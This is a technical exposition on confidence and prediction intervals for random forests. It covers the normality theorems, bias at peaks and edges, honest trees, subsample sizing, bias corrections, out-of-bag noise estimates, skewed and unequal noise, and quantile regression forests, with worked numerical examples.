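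where $\hat V$ is the estimate of the sampling variance $V$. The interval contains $m$ when this ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If all three premises hold, the first term in the brackets is a standard normal variable, the second is 0 and the square root in front is 1.

### Averaging over trees does not make the forecast normal

By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent quantities is approximately normal if none of them dominates. A forest averages hundreds of trees, but they are independent only given the training data, so averaging over trees makes only the Monte Carlo error approximately normal. The forecast of the infinite ensemble also varies from one training set to the next, and growing more trees does not change the shape of that variation. If that variation is normal, it is because the forecast averages over many training cases.

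Fully grown trees with a single predictor show what can go wrong. In a large bootstrap ensemble, the case nearest the prediction point has a weight of 0.63, and the others share the remaining 0.37. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, whatever the value of the predictor. The forecast is then at least 0.63 if the nearest case has outcome 1 and at most 0.37 if it has outcome 0, so it never falls between these values, even with unlimited data and trees.

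The correct standard error here is 0.204, so the interval is the forecast ± 0.40. The interval misses the conditional mean of 0.1 whenever the nearest case has outcome 1. Coverage is therefore 90%, and the forecast is too high in every miss. The forecast would be normal if the noise were normal, because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is normal. Larger leaves would also bring the forecast closer to normal by spreading the weight over more cases.

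### What the theorems require

Proofs of normality split the forecast into a sum of the effects of individual cases and a remainder that contains their interactions. The terms of the sum are independent, so the central limit theorem can apply to it. The remainder must be small in comparison.

For trees grown on subsamples of k of the n cases, Wager and Athey prove that the remainder has an expected square of at most $(k/n)^2v$, where $v$ is the variance of a single tree. The sum has variance $(k/n)\nu v$, where $\nu$ is the share of a tree's variance that comes from the separate effects of its cases. The remainder is therefore at most

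$$\frac{k/n}{\nu}$$

times as large as the sum. This explains why the theorems use subsamples: a tree may depend heavily on interactions, but averaging over small subsamples reduces their contribution faster than it reduces the separate effects.

For fully grown trees with one predictor and a flat conditional mean, $\nu$ is about one half. With subsamples of a tenth of the data, the bound is 20%, and the actual ratio is about 5%. With more predictors, $\nu$ can be much smaller. Wager and Athey show that it falls no faster than $1/(\ln k)^d$ for their trees with $d$ predictors, so they need $k(\ln n)^d/n$ to approach zero. Subsamples can then grow almost as fast as the data, but this condition may be of little use for a real data set. With 10,000 cases and five predictors, $(\ln n)^5$ is about 66,000.

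Mentch and Hooker require k to grow more slowly than √n and the covariance ζ₁ between two trees with one case in common not to approach zero. But ζ₁ is at most the variance of a single tree divided by k, so if that variance is bounded, as their theorem assumes, ζ₁ must approach zero as k grows. Taken literally, the theorem covers only subsamples of a fixed size. Replacing the condition on ζ₁ with one on $\nu$, which is kζ₁ divided by the tree variance, avoids the contradiction.

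Their simulations still support the general idea. Histograms of 250 forecasts matched the predicted normal curve when k was slightly above √n. The histograms looked less normal with subsamples of 200 from 1,000 cases, or with full bootstrap samples.

Mayala, Scornet and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests*, get more explicit results by studying simpler trees, in which each cut uses a randomly chosen predictor and falls at the midpoint. Because the cuts don't depend on the data, the researchers can derive the forecast's variance exactly for large samples. Even for these trees, k must become negligible relative to n if the trees have no more leaves than training cases.

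Cattaneo, Klusowski and Underwood (2023), in *Inference with Mondrian Random Forests*, also make the cuts independent of the data, but place them at random positions. If the outcomes have bounded third moments, the error in their normal approximation is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{cases in a typical leaf}}}+\frac1B$$

In their simulation with 1,000 cases and two predictors, the most accurate forest without a bias correction had only about four cases in a typical leaf. Because the simulated noise was normal, such small leaves did little to distort the shape of the forecast's distribution, but they could distort it more if the noise were strongly skewed.

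Default random forests do not meet the conditions of any of these theorems. With 1,000 cases, a bootstrap sample contains about 632 distinct cases, while √1000 is about 32. The trees are deep, and they use the same outcomes to choose the cuts and to compute the leaf averages. Wager and Athey also require every cut to leave at least a fixed share of the cases on each side. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that this excludes the standard tree algorithm, and they consider the existing theory for intervals from fully adaptive forests unsatisfactory.

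The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the forecasts of a default forest may still be close to normal. This is most plausible when the outcomes have roughly normal noise or when many cases share the weight. In the example with rare outcomes, a distribution with a large gap reduced coverage by only five percentage points, but bias can reduce it much more.

### Bias at peaks and edges

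Suppose a single predictor x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the conditional mean is 10 − 20|x|, which peaks at 10 when x = 0 and falls to −10 at either end. In a leaf from −0.1 to 0.1, the average distance from zero is 0.05, so the leaf's expected average is 10 − 20 × 0.05 = 9. The table compares leaves of the same width in three places.

| Prediction point | Leaf | Conditional mean | Expected leaf average | Bias |
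|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (peak) | −0.1 to 0.1 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.5 (slope) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (edge) | 0.8 to 1 | −10 | −8 | +2 |

Averaging over trees helps on the slope, where one tree's leaf may extend further left and another's further right, so their errors tend to cancel. At the peak, every leaf includes cases with a conditional mean below 10. At the edge, every leaf extends inwards, and the error grows if we forecast beyond the range of the data.

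If the forecast is normal and the standard error is correct, coverage depends only on the ratio $r=|b|/\sqrt V$:

$$\text{coverage}=\Phi(1.96-r)-\Phi(-1.96-r)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Bias in standard errors | Coverage of the conditional mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 15% |

With a standard error of 0.5, the bias of 1 at the peak is two standard errors, so the interval contains the conditional mean less than half the time. More data can make this worse. If we collect four times as many cases and keep the same leaves, the standard error halves to 0.25, the bias stays at 1, and coverage falls to 2%. If we instead use the extra cases to make the leaves a quarter as wide, the bias falls to 0.25. Each leaf then holds about as many cases as before, so the standard error stays near 0.5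 and coverage rises to 92%.

The ensemble predictions in Mentch and Hooker's coverage experiments are also biased in this way. For their curved function of five predictors, the true value at the prediction point is 18.62, but the expected ensemble prediction was 17.43 with 500 cases and 17.56 with 1,000. Their intervals contained the expected prediction at least 98% of the time, but an interval centred on a typical forecast would need a half-width of more than 1 to contain the true value.

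### Honest trees

Ordinary trees have a further source of bias, because they use the same outcomes twice. In another invented field trial, fertiliser has no effect. Three plots receive doses of 1, 2 and 3 units. One plot, equally likely to be any of the three, yields 12 tonnes, and the other two yield nothing. The conditional mean yield is therefore 4 tonnes at every dose.

Fitting a tree with one cut places the cut where it best separates the unusual plot from the rest. When the middle plot has the high yield, the two possible cuts are equally good, so the table shows the average of their forecasts.

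| Plot that yields 12 tonnes | Forecast at dose 1 | Forecast at dose 2 | Forecast at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The forecasts are too high at both edges and too low in the middle, although the conditional mean is flat. A single cut isolates an outlier at the edge, while an outlier in the middle shares its leaf with a neighbour.

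Wager and Athey found the same problem in a larger simulation. Their ten predictors had no relation to the outcome, and the treatment greatly raised the outcomes of about 5% of those treated. At a corner of the predictor space, forests of ordinary trees with small leaves had a bias far larger than their sampling variation. The bias increased with the number of cases, apparently because there were more opportunities for splits to push outliers into corners. Forests of honest trees had no visible bias at any sample size.

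Their main method for growing an honest tree has three steps:

1. Draw a subsample without replacement and divide it into two halves.
2. Use the outcomes in one half to choose the cuts.
3. Use only the outcomes in the other half to compute the leaf averages.

If the cuts in the field trial were chosen from separate data, they would not depend on which plot had the high yield, so the expected forecast would be 4 at every dose. The halves change from tree to tree, so the forest as a whole uses every case for both tasks.

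Each leaf average still uses only half of the subsample, which can reduce accuracy. Wager and Athey cite earlier work in which honesty made forecasts worse on some standard data sets. In their own comparison, honest and ordinary forests were about equally accurate at their best settings. But the ordinary forest needed about 64 cases per leaf, far more than the usual recommendations of 5 to 10. The honest forest worked well with a wide range of leaf sizes, including one case per leaf.

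Honesty doesn't remove the bias from averaging over a leaf. An honest leaf from −0.1 to 0.1 still has an expected average of 9 at the peak. The leaves must also shrink quickly enough to make this bias negligible.

### How large the subsamples must be

Larger subsamples allow smaller leaves, which reduces bias, but they also make the trees more alike and increase the sampling variance. Wager and Athey illustrate this with two predictors and a conditional mean of $|x_1|+|x_2|$. At the corner where both predictors are zero, the bias of an honest forest shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ and its variance is proportional to $k/n$. Therefore

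$$\frac{|b|}{\sqrt V}\ \propto\ \frac{1/\sqrt k}{\sqrt{k/n}}=\frac{\sqrt n}{k}$$

The bias becomes negligible only if k grows faster than √n. Mentch and Hooker's theorem requires k to grow more slowly than √n, so no choice of k satisfies both conditions in this example. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and there are 10,000 cases, subsamples of 50 give a bias of two standard errors and coverage of 48%. Subsamples of 400 reduce the bias to a quarter of a standard error and raise coverage to 94%.

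Wager and Athey's theorem for the conditional mean sets k proportional to $n^\beta$, with β below 1 but above a minimum. If every predictor is equally likely to supply each cut, and each cut leaves at least 20% of the cases on either side, that minimum is approximately

$$1-\frac{1}{1+7.2d}$$

β must exceed 0.935 with two predictors and 0.986 with ten. The theorem also assumes that the predictors are independent and uniformly distributed, that the conditional mean has no jumps, and that the forest has infinitely many trees. Under these conditions, the forecast is approximately normal around the conditional mean, and the infinitesimal jackknife gives a consistent variance estimate. *Conditional Distribution Estimation for Functional Responses with Random Forests* (2026) applies this result to forests that predict whole curves.

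Mayala and colleagues have a similar result for their midpoint trees. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of leaves must grow faster than $n^{0.58}$ with two predictors and $n^{0.87}$ with ten. More predictors require more leaves because each cut narrows a leaf in only one direction.

Wager and Athey's simulations show how much the subsample size matters. They used honest forests to estimate treatment effects, the differences between expected outcomes with and without treatment. The effect depended smoothly on two predictors and not on the others. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals over random test points, with as many trees as cases and ten simulated data sets per setting.

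| Subsample as share of n | 1,000 cases, 2 predictors | 1,000 cases, 8 predictors | 10,000 cases, 8 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 6% | 56% |
| 20% | 69% | 20% | 70% |
| 25% | 79% | 31% | 74% |
| 33% | 89% | 53% | 80% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% | 87% |
| 67% | 90% | 70% | 91% |

Small subsamples lowered coverage because they produced precise but biased forecasts. With 1,000 cases, even the smallest subsamples in the table were three times √n. Coverage also fell when subsamples contained 67% of the cases. At least with eight predictors, this happened because the average variance estimate dropped from 0.06 to 0.04 while the forecasts became only slightly more accurate.

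A sharper peak makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the treatment effect rose steeply towards one corner. With 10,000 cases and subsamples of 2,000, coverage was 94% with two predictors, 84% with four and 73% with eight, while the mean squared error stayed between 0.02 and 0.03. Wager and Athey attribute most of the loss in coverage to bias. Coverage also falls when the effect depends on more predictors. With 5,000 cases and 12 predictors, it was 86% when two of them mattered and 59% when six did.

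### Tuning for accuracy leaves too much bias

Most users choose a forest's settings to minimise its prediction error, but those settings are poorly suited to confidence intervals. The mean squared error of the forecast is $b^2+V$, and the settings that minimise it usually leave the squared bias and the variance at a similar size. The bias then remains a substantial fraction of the standard error however many cases there are.

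The Mondrian forests of Cattaneo and colleagues allow an exact calculation. A parameter λ controls how finely the random cuts divide the predictor space. With one predictor between 0 and 1, it is the average number of cuts. For a smooth conditional mean and a large forest, $b$ is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$ and $V$ to $\lambda^d$. Setting the derivative of $b^2+V$ to zero gives $4b^2=dV$, so at the most accurate setting

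$$\frac{|b|}{\sqrt V}=\frac{\sqrt d}{2}$$

By the coverage formula above, a 95% interval then covers the conditional mean 92% of the time with one predictor, 89% with two, 83% with four and 65% with ten. More data would not improve coverage if we retuned the forest for accuracy each time.

*Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025) makes the same distinction for grouped data, such as repeated measurements of the same patients. The subsampling rate that gives the best accuracy balances the bounds on squared bias and variance. For valid intervals, the paper uses rates at which the variance dominates.

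### Correcting the bias

Cattaneo and colleagues also remove part of the bias directly. They grow one forest with parameter λ and a finer one with 1.5λ, then combine their forecasts:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{corrected}}=1.8\,\hat\theta_{\text{fine}}-0.8\,\hat\theta_{\text{coarse}}$$

Suppose the true value at a rounded peak is 10 and the coarse forest's expected prediction is 9. The fine forest's bias is smaller by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, so its expected prediction is 9.56, and the combination gives 1.8 × 9.56 − 0.8 × 9 = 10. At a sharp peak, such as that of 10 − 20|x|, the bias shrinks only in proportion to the width of the leaves. The fine forest's expected prediction is then 9.33 and the combination gives 9.6, which leaves 40% of the coarse forest's bias.

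The simulations tested the correction at the top of a rounded peak in the conditional mean, which was a sum of sine curves. Each of the 3,000 simulated data sets had 1,000 cases, and each forest had 800 trees. In the table, "ideal" means the value of λ that theory gives for the best accuracy of the uncorrected forest. This value depends on the unknown function. "Estimated" means a value chosen from the data.

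| Predictors | λ | Bias in standard errors, uncorrected | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideal | 0.49 | 92.9% | 94.7% | 43% |
| 1 | Estimated | 1.01 | 82.5% | 95.3% | 43% |
| 2 | Ideal | 0.73 | 84.9% | 92.6% | 66% |
| 2 | Estimated | 1.34 | 71.1% | 94.9% | 77% |

The biases at the ideal settings, 0.49 and 0.73, are close to the predicted values of 0.50 and 0.71. The correction works well, but it makes the intervals much wider because the difference between two noisy forecasts adds variance. The remaining shortfall in the third row arises mainly because the standard error was underestimated by about 12% on average.

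This is good evidence that bias correction can restore coverage, but only for a smooth function of one or two predictors and trees whose cuts don't depend on the data. The method doesn't correct bias at the edges, and nobody has shown that the same weights would work for an ordinary random forest, whose bias doesn't necessarily shrink at a known rate.

Ghosal and Hooker proposed a correction in 2021 that works with ordinary trees. They fit a second forest to the out-of-bag errors of the first and add the two forecasts. At the sharp peak, suppose each forest acts as a moving average over 0.1 on either side. The first predicts 9 on average. Its errors are largest at the peak and fall to zero 0.1 away, so the second forest adds 0.33, bringing the forecast to 9.33. This removes a third of the bias but again adds some variance.

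### The cost of using 1.96 with an estimated standard error

The multiplier 1.96 is correct only if the standard error is known. When it is estimated, the coverage lost when the estimate is too small exceeds the coverage gained when it is too large. If the variance estimate behaves like one from normal data with a given number of degrees of freedom, the correct multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, as in the cheap bootstrap. Using 1.96 instead gives coverage of 89% with 5 degrees of freedom and 92% with 10.

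For estimates from trees, the relevant degrees of freedom depend on how noisy the variance estimate is, and can be far below the number of cases or trees. Since a variance estimate with ν degrees of freedom has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/\nu}$, we can invert the formula:

$$\nu_{\text{effective}}=\frac{2}{(\text{relative standard deviation of }\hat V)^2}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example with 1,000 cases, a sampling variance of 4 and a within-ensemble variance of 12.

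| Variance estimate | Relative Monte Carlo SD | Effective degrees of freedom | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bootstrap ensembles of 500 trees | 82% | 3 | 86% |
| Corrected jackknife-after-bootstrap, 500 trees | 50% | 8 | 91% |
| Corrected infinitesimal jackknife, 500 trees | 31% | 21 | 94% |
| Pairs of trees in little bags, 500 trees | 20% | 50 | 94% |

These figures are approximate and account only for Monte Carlo noise. The variance estimate also changes with the training data, so its effective degrees of freedom are lower in practice. The cheap bootstrap has known degrees of freedom, which avoids this guesswork. For the infinitesimal jackknife, RoyChowdhury and Lam point out that the coverage guarantee assumes infinitely many trees, and that no guarantee is known when the number of trees is only proportional to n.

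A t quantile corrects for noise in the standard error but not for bias in it. For the fully grown trees with one predictor, the infinitesimal jackknife captured half of the sampling variance even with unlimited trees. If the forecast is normal and unbiased, the nominal 95% interval then has 83% coverage. The jackknife-after-bootstrap overestimated the variance by 46%, which gives 98% coverage under the same assumptions.

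Errors in the standard error can add to the effect of bias on coverage or offset it. With a bias of one true standard error, coverage is 64% if the variance estimate is half the true value and 91% if the estimate is 46% too large. Coverage near 95% in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that all three premises hold, since an overestimated standard error may be compensating for bias.

### Uses of an interval for the expected prediction

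Mentch and Hooker argue that an interval is useful even if it covers only the expected ensemble prediction. A held-out test set can measure a forest's accuracy, but it does not directly measure how much a forecast depends on the particular training data. A wide interval shows where the forest is unstable.

They also describe the interval as a reasonable range for the forecast after retraining on new data. That range should be wider, because the old and new forecasts both vary and their difference has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the new forecast only 83% of the time, and 95% coverage requires ±2.77.

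The same theory also provides a test of whether a predictor affects the forecasts. For the bird sightings, Mentch and Hooker compared ensembles grown with and without the month of the report, at 20 test points. Their test statistic was 4,233, far above the 31.4 needed for significance at the 5% level. But when they replaced the months with random values, the statistic was still significant, at 58. Random months cannot affect the true frequency of sightings, so a difference between two expected predictions does not prove a difference between conditional means. They therefore also compared ensembles grown with the real months and with the random ones. That statistic was 2,336, which is much better evidence that the month matters.

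Intervals for the expected prediction are thus suitable for checking stability, planning for retraining and comparing models. A farmer who wants to know whether the average yield at a certain dose exceeds the break-even point needs an interval for the conditional mean. Intervals for the expected prediction can serve that purpose only with a bias correction or good reason to believe that the bias is small at that dose.

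## Normal prediction intervals for a new outcome

A farmer who has to rent storage for one plot's harvest needs an interval that accounts for the noise in that plot's yield. A confidence interval leaves this noise out. In the running example, where the noise variance is 25 and the sampling variance is 4, the 95% confidence interval covers only 53% of new outcomes.

More data makes this worse, because it reduces the standard error but not the noise. The table assumes normal errors, no bias, enough trees to ignore Monte Carlo error, and a sampling variance inversely proportional to the number of cases.

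| Training cases | Standard error | Half-width of confidence interval | Its coverage of new outcomes | Half-width needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2 | 3.92 | 53% | 10.55 |
| 4n | 1 | 1.96 | 30% | 9.99 |
| 16n | 0.5 | 0.98 | 15% | 9.85 |
| 100n | 0.2 | 0.39 | 6% | 9.81 |

The decline can be slower in practice. For fully grown bootstrap trees with one predictor, the sampling variance stays at 0.46 times the noise variance, so coverage would stay at 73% no matter how much data we collected.

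The normal prediction interval adds the noise variance to that of the forecast:

$$\hat\theta_B \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}+\hat V}$$

The noise variance estimate usually matters most. If we used 2 instead of 4 for the sampling variance in the example, the interval would be only 3.5% too narrow.

### Out-of-bag errors as an estimate of the noise

The ensemble's errors are smaller on its training cases than on new cases, because each training case helped determine its own forecast. With fully grown trees and one predictor, a training case has a weight of 0.63 in its own forecast. An interval based on these errors would cover only 53% of new outcomes.

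Out-of-bag errors avoid this problem. Split the error for case i into two parts, where $m_i$ is the conditional mean and $\hat\theta_{(-i)}$ the out-of-bag prediction:

$$Y_i-\hat\theta_{(-i)}=(Y_i-m_i)+(m_i-\hat\theta_{(-i)})$$

The first part is the noise of case i. The trees behind the second part never saw that case, so the two parts are uncorrelated. Ramosaj and Pauly (2018), in *Consistent Estimation of Residual Variance with Random Forest Out-Of-Bag Errors*, use this to show that the expected squared error is the noise variance plus the forest's mean squared error in estimating the conditional mean. Apart from Monte Carlo error, this gives

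$$E[\text{MSE}_{\text{oob}}]\approx\sigma^2+b^2+V$$

with each term averaged over the cases. If the forest approaches the true conditional mean as data accumulate, the last two terms vanish and the out-of-bag error converges to the noise variance.

With a few hundred cases, those terms can be much larger than the noise. Lu and Hardin (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation*, simulated forests with 200 training cases and ten predictors and measured their squared bias and their squared error on new cases. Subtracting the squared bias and the noise variance from the squared error gives the ensemble's variance.

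| Conditional mean | Noise variance | Squared bias | Ensemble variance | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Straight line, one predictor | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Step of 10, one predictor | 1 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 2.01 |
| Curved, five predictors | 1 | 5.14 | 0.88 | 7.02 |
| Curved, five predictors | 100 | 5.14 | 7.06 | 112.21 |

The total would overestimate the noise variance by a factor of seven in the fourth row but by only 12% in the fifth. Most of the excess in the fourth row comes from bias.

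### Counting the ensemble's variance twice

A user who puts the out-of-bag error into the formula as the "noise variance" and then adds the sampling variance has counted the latter twice. In the running example, the out-of-bag error is about 25 + 4 = 29. Adding another 4 gives 33, and the interval is too wide by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{33}{29}}=1.067$$

or about 7%. Its coverage is 96.3% instead of 95%.

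The mistake widens the interval more when the variance estimate is itself too large. With 1,000 cases and 500 trees, the uncorrected infinitesimal jackknife averages 28 instead of 4. Adding 28 to the out-of-bag error makes the interval 40% too wide and raises coverage to 99.4%.

The simplest remedy is to use the out-of-bag error alone:

$$\hat\theta_B \pm 1.96\sqrt{\text{MSE}_{\text{oob}}}$$

This needs no separate standard error for the ensemble and allows for bias on average. But every case gets the same width, so the interval is too narrow where the bias or the sampling variance is unusually large.

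### Corrected estimates of the noise variance

Some users want the noise variance for its own sake, for example to compare how much test scores vary in different groups. Mendez and Lohr (2011), in *Estimating residual variance in random forest regression*, proposed two estimators for this purpose. One subtracts a bootstrap estimate of the excess from the out-of-bag error. Ramosaj and Pauly describe a version with four steps:

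1. Treat the out-of-bag predictions as the true conditional means.
2. Add simulated noise whose variance equals that of the out-of-bag errors.
3. Put the simulated outcomes into the leaves of the existing trees and recompute the out-of-bag predictions.
4. Average the squared differences between the new and old predictions, and subtract the result from the out-of-bag error.

The other estimator uses pairs of cases that often share a leaf. If two cases have the same conditional mean, half the squared difference between their outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance.

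Termenon (2012), in *Special Session on Random Forest and Ensembles*, summarises the simulations, which used 1,000 data sets per setting and 300 trees per forest. The bootstrap correction had a lower mean squared error than the plain out-of-bag estimate. Comparing cases in shared leaves generally worked less well with fewer than 1,000 cases but very well with 3,000. The bootstrap-corrected estimate can be negative when the noise is small, and the recommendation is to replace negative estimates with zero.

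Ramosaj and Pauly also derived a shortcut that avoids the bootstrap by multiplying the estimate by $1-1/k^2$, where k is the number of cases drawn for each tree. For k = 100, this lowers the estimate by 0.01%. The shortcut uses only a lower bound on the bootstrap correction, and the bound is too small to be useful.

Even a perfect correction can make a prediction interval too narrow. In the fourth row of the table above, the true noise variance plus the ensemble's variance is 1.88, but the mean squared error of the forecast is 7.02. If the errors were normal overall, an interval based on 1.88 would cover only 69% of new outcomes, because it leaves out the bias. A prediction interval must account for the excess that makes the out-of-bag error a poor estimate of the noise.

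### Ramosaj's simulations

Ramosaj (2021), in *Interpretable Machines*, studied the interval based on the out-of-bag error alone. He proved that its marginal coverage approaches the intended level if the forest is consistent and the noise is normal with constant variance. He also proposed a correction for having only B trees, which replaces the out-of-bag error with

$$\left|\text{MSE}_{\text{oob}}-\frac8B\Big(\max_i\hat\theta_{(-i)}^2+\text{MSE}_{\text{oob}}(1+4\ln n)\Big)\right|$$

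A third version averages the corrected and uncorrected values.

The correction subtracts an upper bound on the effect of using finitely many trees, and this bound can be far too large. In the running example with 1,000 cases, 500 trees and a largest out-of-bag prediction of 10 tonnes, each out-of-bag prediction averages about 184 trees, so the actual effect is 12/184, or 0.07. The formula instead subtracts 14.9, leaving 14.1 of the original 29. An interval based on 14.1 would cover 83% of new outcomes, and the averaged version would cover 91%.

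The correction also depends on where the outcome scale starts. If we added 90 to every outcome, the noise would not change, but the formula would subtract 173 instead of 14.9. Taking the absolute value would then turn the negative result into 144, five times the uncorrected estimate.

Ramosaj compared the intervals in a large simulation with these settings:

- ten predictors, with five patterns of correlation between them
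- four conditional means: linear, polynomial, trigonometric and one with a jump
- normal, t, exponential and log-normal noise
- 100, 500 or 1,000 training cases
- a variance of the conditional mean equal to 0.5, 1 or 3 times that of the noise

Each setting had 1,000 runs. When signal and noise had equal variance, the uncorrected interval had marginal coverage close to 95%, while the corrected interval was shorter and had lower coverage. With three times as much signal as noise, the uncorrected interval was again more accurate than the corrected one. Ramosaj nevertheless preferred the averaged version for coverage at fixed predictor values, where its coverage was close to 95% and its intervals were shorter.

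A follow-up gives less support to that preference. Ramosaj, Tulowietzki and Pauly (2021), in *On the Relation between Prediction and Imputation Accuracy under Missing Covariates*, used the same four conditional means with normal noise and measured coverage at fixed predictor values. With complete data, the uncorrected interval had accurate coverage, while the corrected and averaged versions tended to cover too little. Coverage of the averaged version improved when the researchers deleted some predictor values and filled them in with estimates, probably because doing so increased the out-of-bag error. The uncorrected interval is the better default because it needs no arbitrary adjustment and performed well in both studies.

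Ramosaj also tried the same approach with two boosting methods, which grow trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. These intervals covered only about 3% of new outcomes, probably because the residuals came from the same cases used to train the models.

### Unequal noise

In all of Ramosaj's simulations, every case had the same noise variance. Suppose instead that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the cases and 3 in the other half, and that the forest estimates the conditional mean perfectly. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the pooled interval is ±1.96√5, or ±4.38.

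| Cases | Half-width needed for 95% | Coverage of ±4.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise SD 1 | 1.96 | almost 100% |
| Noise SD 3 | 5.88 | 86% |
| All | | 93% |

The interval is more than twice as wide as necessary for the first half and a quarter too narrow for the noisy second half. Widening it to ±4.93 would bring overall coverage to 95%, but coverage in the noisy half would still be only 90%.

Overall coverage also depends on the mix of cases. Folie and Hutchinson warn that intervals of constant width generalise poorly when the noise varies between cases or when new cases come from a different distribution. If 90% of new cases were noisy, the ±4.38 interval would cover 87% of all new outcomes.

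Lu and Hardin address this by estimating the squared error separately at each prediction point, using a weighted average of the squared out-of-bag errors. A training case gets more weight the more often it shares a leaf with the new case in trees that did not train on it. They tested this with 1,000 training cases, where the noise standard deviation was 1 or 3 depending on the sign of one predictor. Their estimates reflected the difference between the two groups, while the pooled estimate was wrong for both.

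That test was favourable because the conditional mean also jumped by 10 at zero, which made the trees likely to split there. In another simulation by Lu and Hardin, one predictor determined the mean and another determined the noise standard deviation, which ranged from 2 to 6. The trees split mainly on the first predictor, so their leaves mixed low-noise and high-noise cases, and the estimated intervals did not adjust to the noise level.

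A second forest fitted to the squared out-of-bag errors can help here, because it can split on whatever predictor affects them. But squared errors vary a lot. For normal noise, their standard deviation is √2 times their mean, so even an average over 50 similar cases has a relative error of about 20%. The second forest therefore needs large leaves or a lot of data.

The choice of residuals determines what the second forest estimates. Squared out-of-bag errors include the ensemble's variance, so adding $\hat V$ would count it twice. O'Connell instead uses products of two residuals, which have an expected value of about σ² + b². Adding a variance estimate for the ensemble then correctly accounts for all parts of the prediction error. The bias term is somewhat too large because each forest that supplies the residuals trains on only half the data.

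### Skewed noise

Take noise that follows an exponential distribution, shifted to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is never below −1 but has a long upper tail. If the forest again estimates the conditional mean perfectly, an interval of ±1.96 misses a new outcome only when the noise exceeds 1.96, which has probability

$$e^{-(1+1.96)}=5.2\%$$

Coverage is 94.8%, very close to the intended 95%, but every miss lies above the interval. If the farmer rented enough storage for the upper limit, expecting to run out 2.5% of the time, the storage would run out twice as often. Outcomes in the lower part of the interval, from −1.96 to −1, are impossible. The shortest 95% interval runs from −1 to 2.00, so the normal interval is 31% longer than necessary.

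The good coverage at 95% is also partly luck:

| Nominal level | Actual coverage | Misses above | Misses below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.8% | 10.2% | 0% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 7.1% | 0% |
| 95% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 99% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |

This helps explain why Ramosaj found the uncorrected interval robust to non-normal noise. He tested 95% intervals and counted misses above and below the interval together, which hides the asymmetry. Intervals that use the empirical distribution of the out-of-bag errors can have different lengths above and below the forecast. Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023), in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*, prove coverage bounds for intervals built from out-of-bag errors, including for forests as standard software grows them.

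### What transforming the outcome can repair

If the noise multiplies the conditional mean instead of adding to it, large outcomes are more variable and more skewed. Taking logarithms can fix both problems. We fit the forest to the logarithm of the outcome, compute the interval on that scale and exponentiate its endpoints. This preserves coverage, because an outcome lies between the exponentiated endpoints exactly when its logarithm lies between the original ones.

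For example, suppose that the logarithm of the yield is normal with mean ln 10 and standard deviation 0.5. The converted interval runs from 3.8 to 26.6 tonnes and misses 2.5% of outcomes on each side. On the original scale, the mean is 11.3 and the standard deviation 6.0, so the normal interval runs from −0.5 to 23.2. It includes impossible negative yields, and the 4.6% of outcomes it misses all lie above it.

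The transformation also changes the forecast. The centre of the logarithmic interval converts back to 10 tonnes, which is the median yield. A farmer who needs the mean, perhaps to add up the expected harvest from many plots, would have to correct the forecast or fit a separate forest to the original yields.

Taking logarithms does not correct every kind of skewness. If exponential noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to conditional means of 10 and 100, the noise on the logarithmic scale is still skewed, and its standard deviations are now unequal, at about 0.1 and 0.01. No transformation of the outcome can equalise the noise of two groups with the same conditional mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3, because a transformation treats equal outcomes from both groups identically. Such groups need intervals whose width depends on the predictors.

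## Intervals built from prediction errors and quantiles instead of the normal curve

The limits of a prediction interval can come from the data instead of from a normal curve. Some methods use the outcomes of training cases that resemble the new one, and others use the errors the ensemble made on cases it had not seen. Either kind of interval can be lopsided, and some also vary in width with the predictors.

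### Quantile regression forests

A forest's forecast is a weighted average of training outcomes. In 2006, Nicolai Meinshausen proposed using the same weights to estimate the whole distribution of the outcome:

1. Grow a forest as usual, but keep all the outcomes in each leaf, not just their mean.
2. For the new case, compute the weight $w_i(x)$ of every training case.
3. For any value $y$, add up the weights of the cases whose outcome is at most $y$:

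$$\hat H(y\mid x)=\sum_{i:\,Y_i\le y} w_i(x)$$

4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this distribution as the 95% interval.

At dose 3.4, the ensemble of three fertiliser trees gave weights of 7/36, 10/36 and 7/36 to the yields of 2, 3 and 4 tonnes, and 4/36 each to the yields of 8, 9 and 10. The mean of this distribution is the forecast, 5 tonnes. Its median is 4, and its 10th and 90th percentiles give an 80% interval from 2 to 10 tonnes.

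Meinshausen proved that, under regularity conditions, the estimated distribution approaches the true one at each fixed set of predictor values. The noise can therefore vary in size and shape with the predictors. But the method must estimate a separate distribution at every point, and these estimates can be inaccurate.

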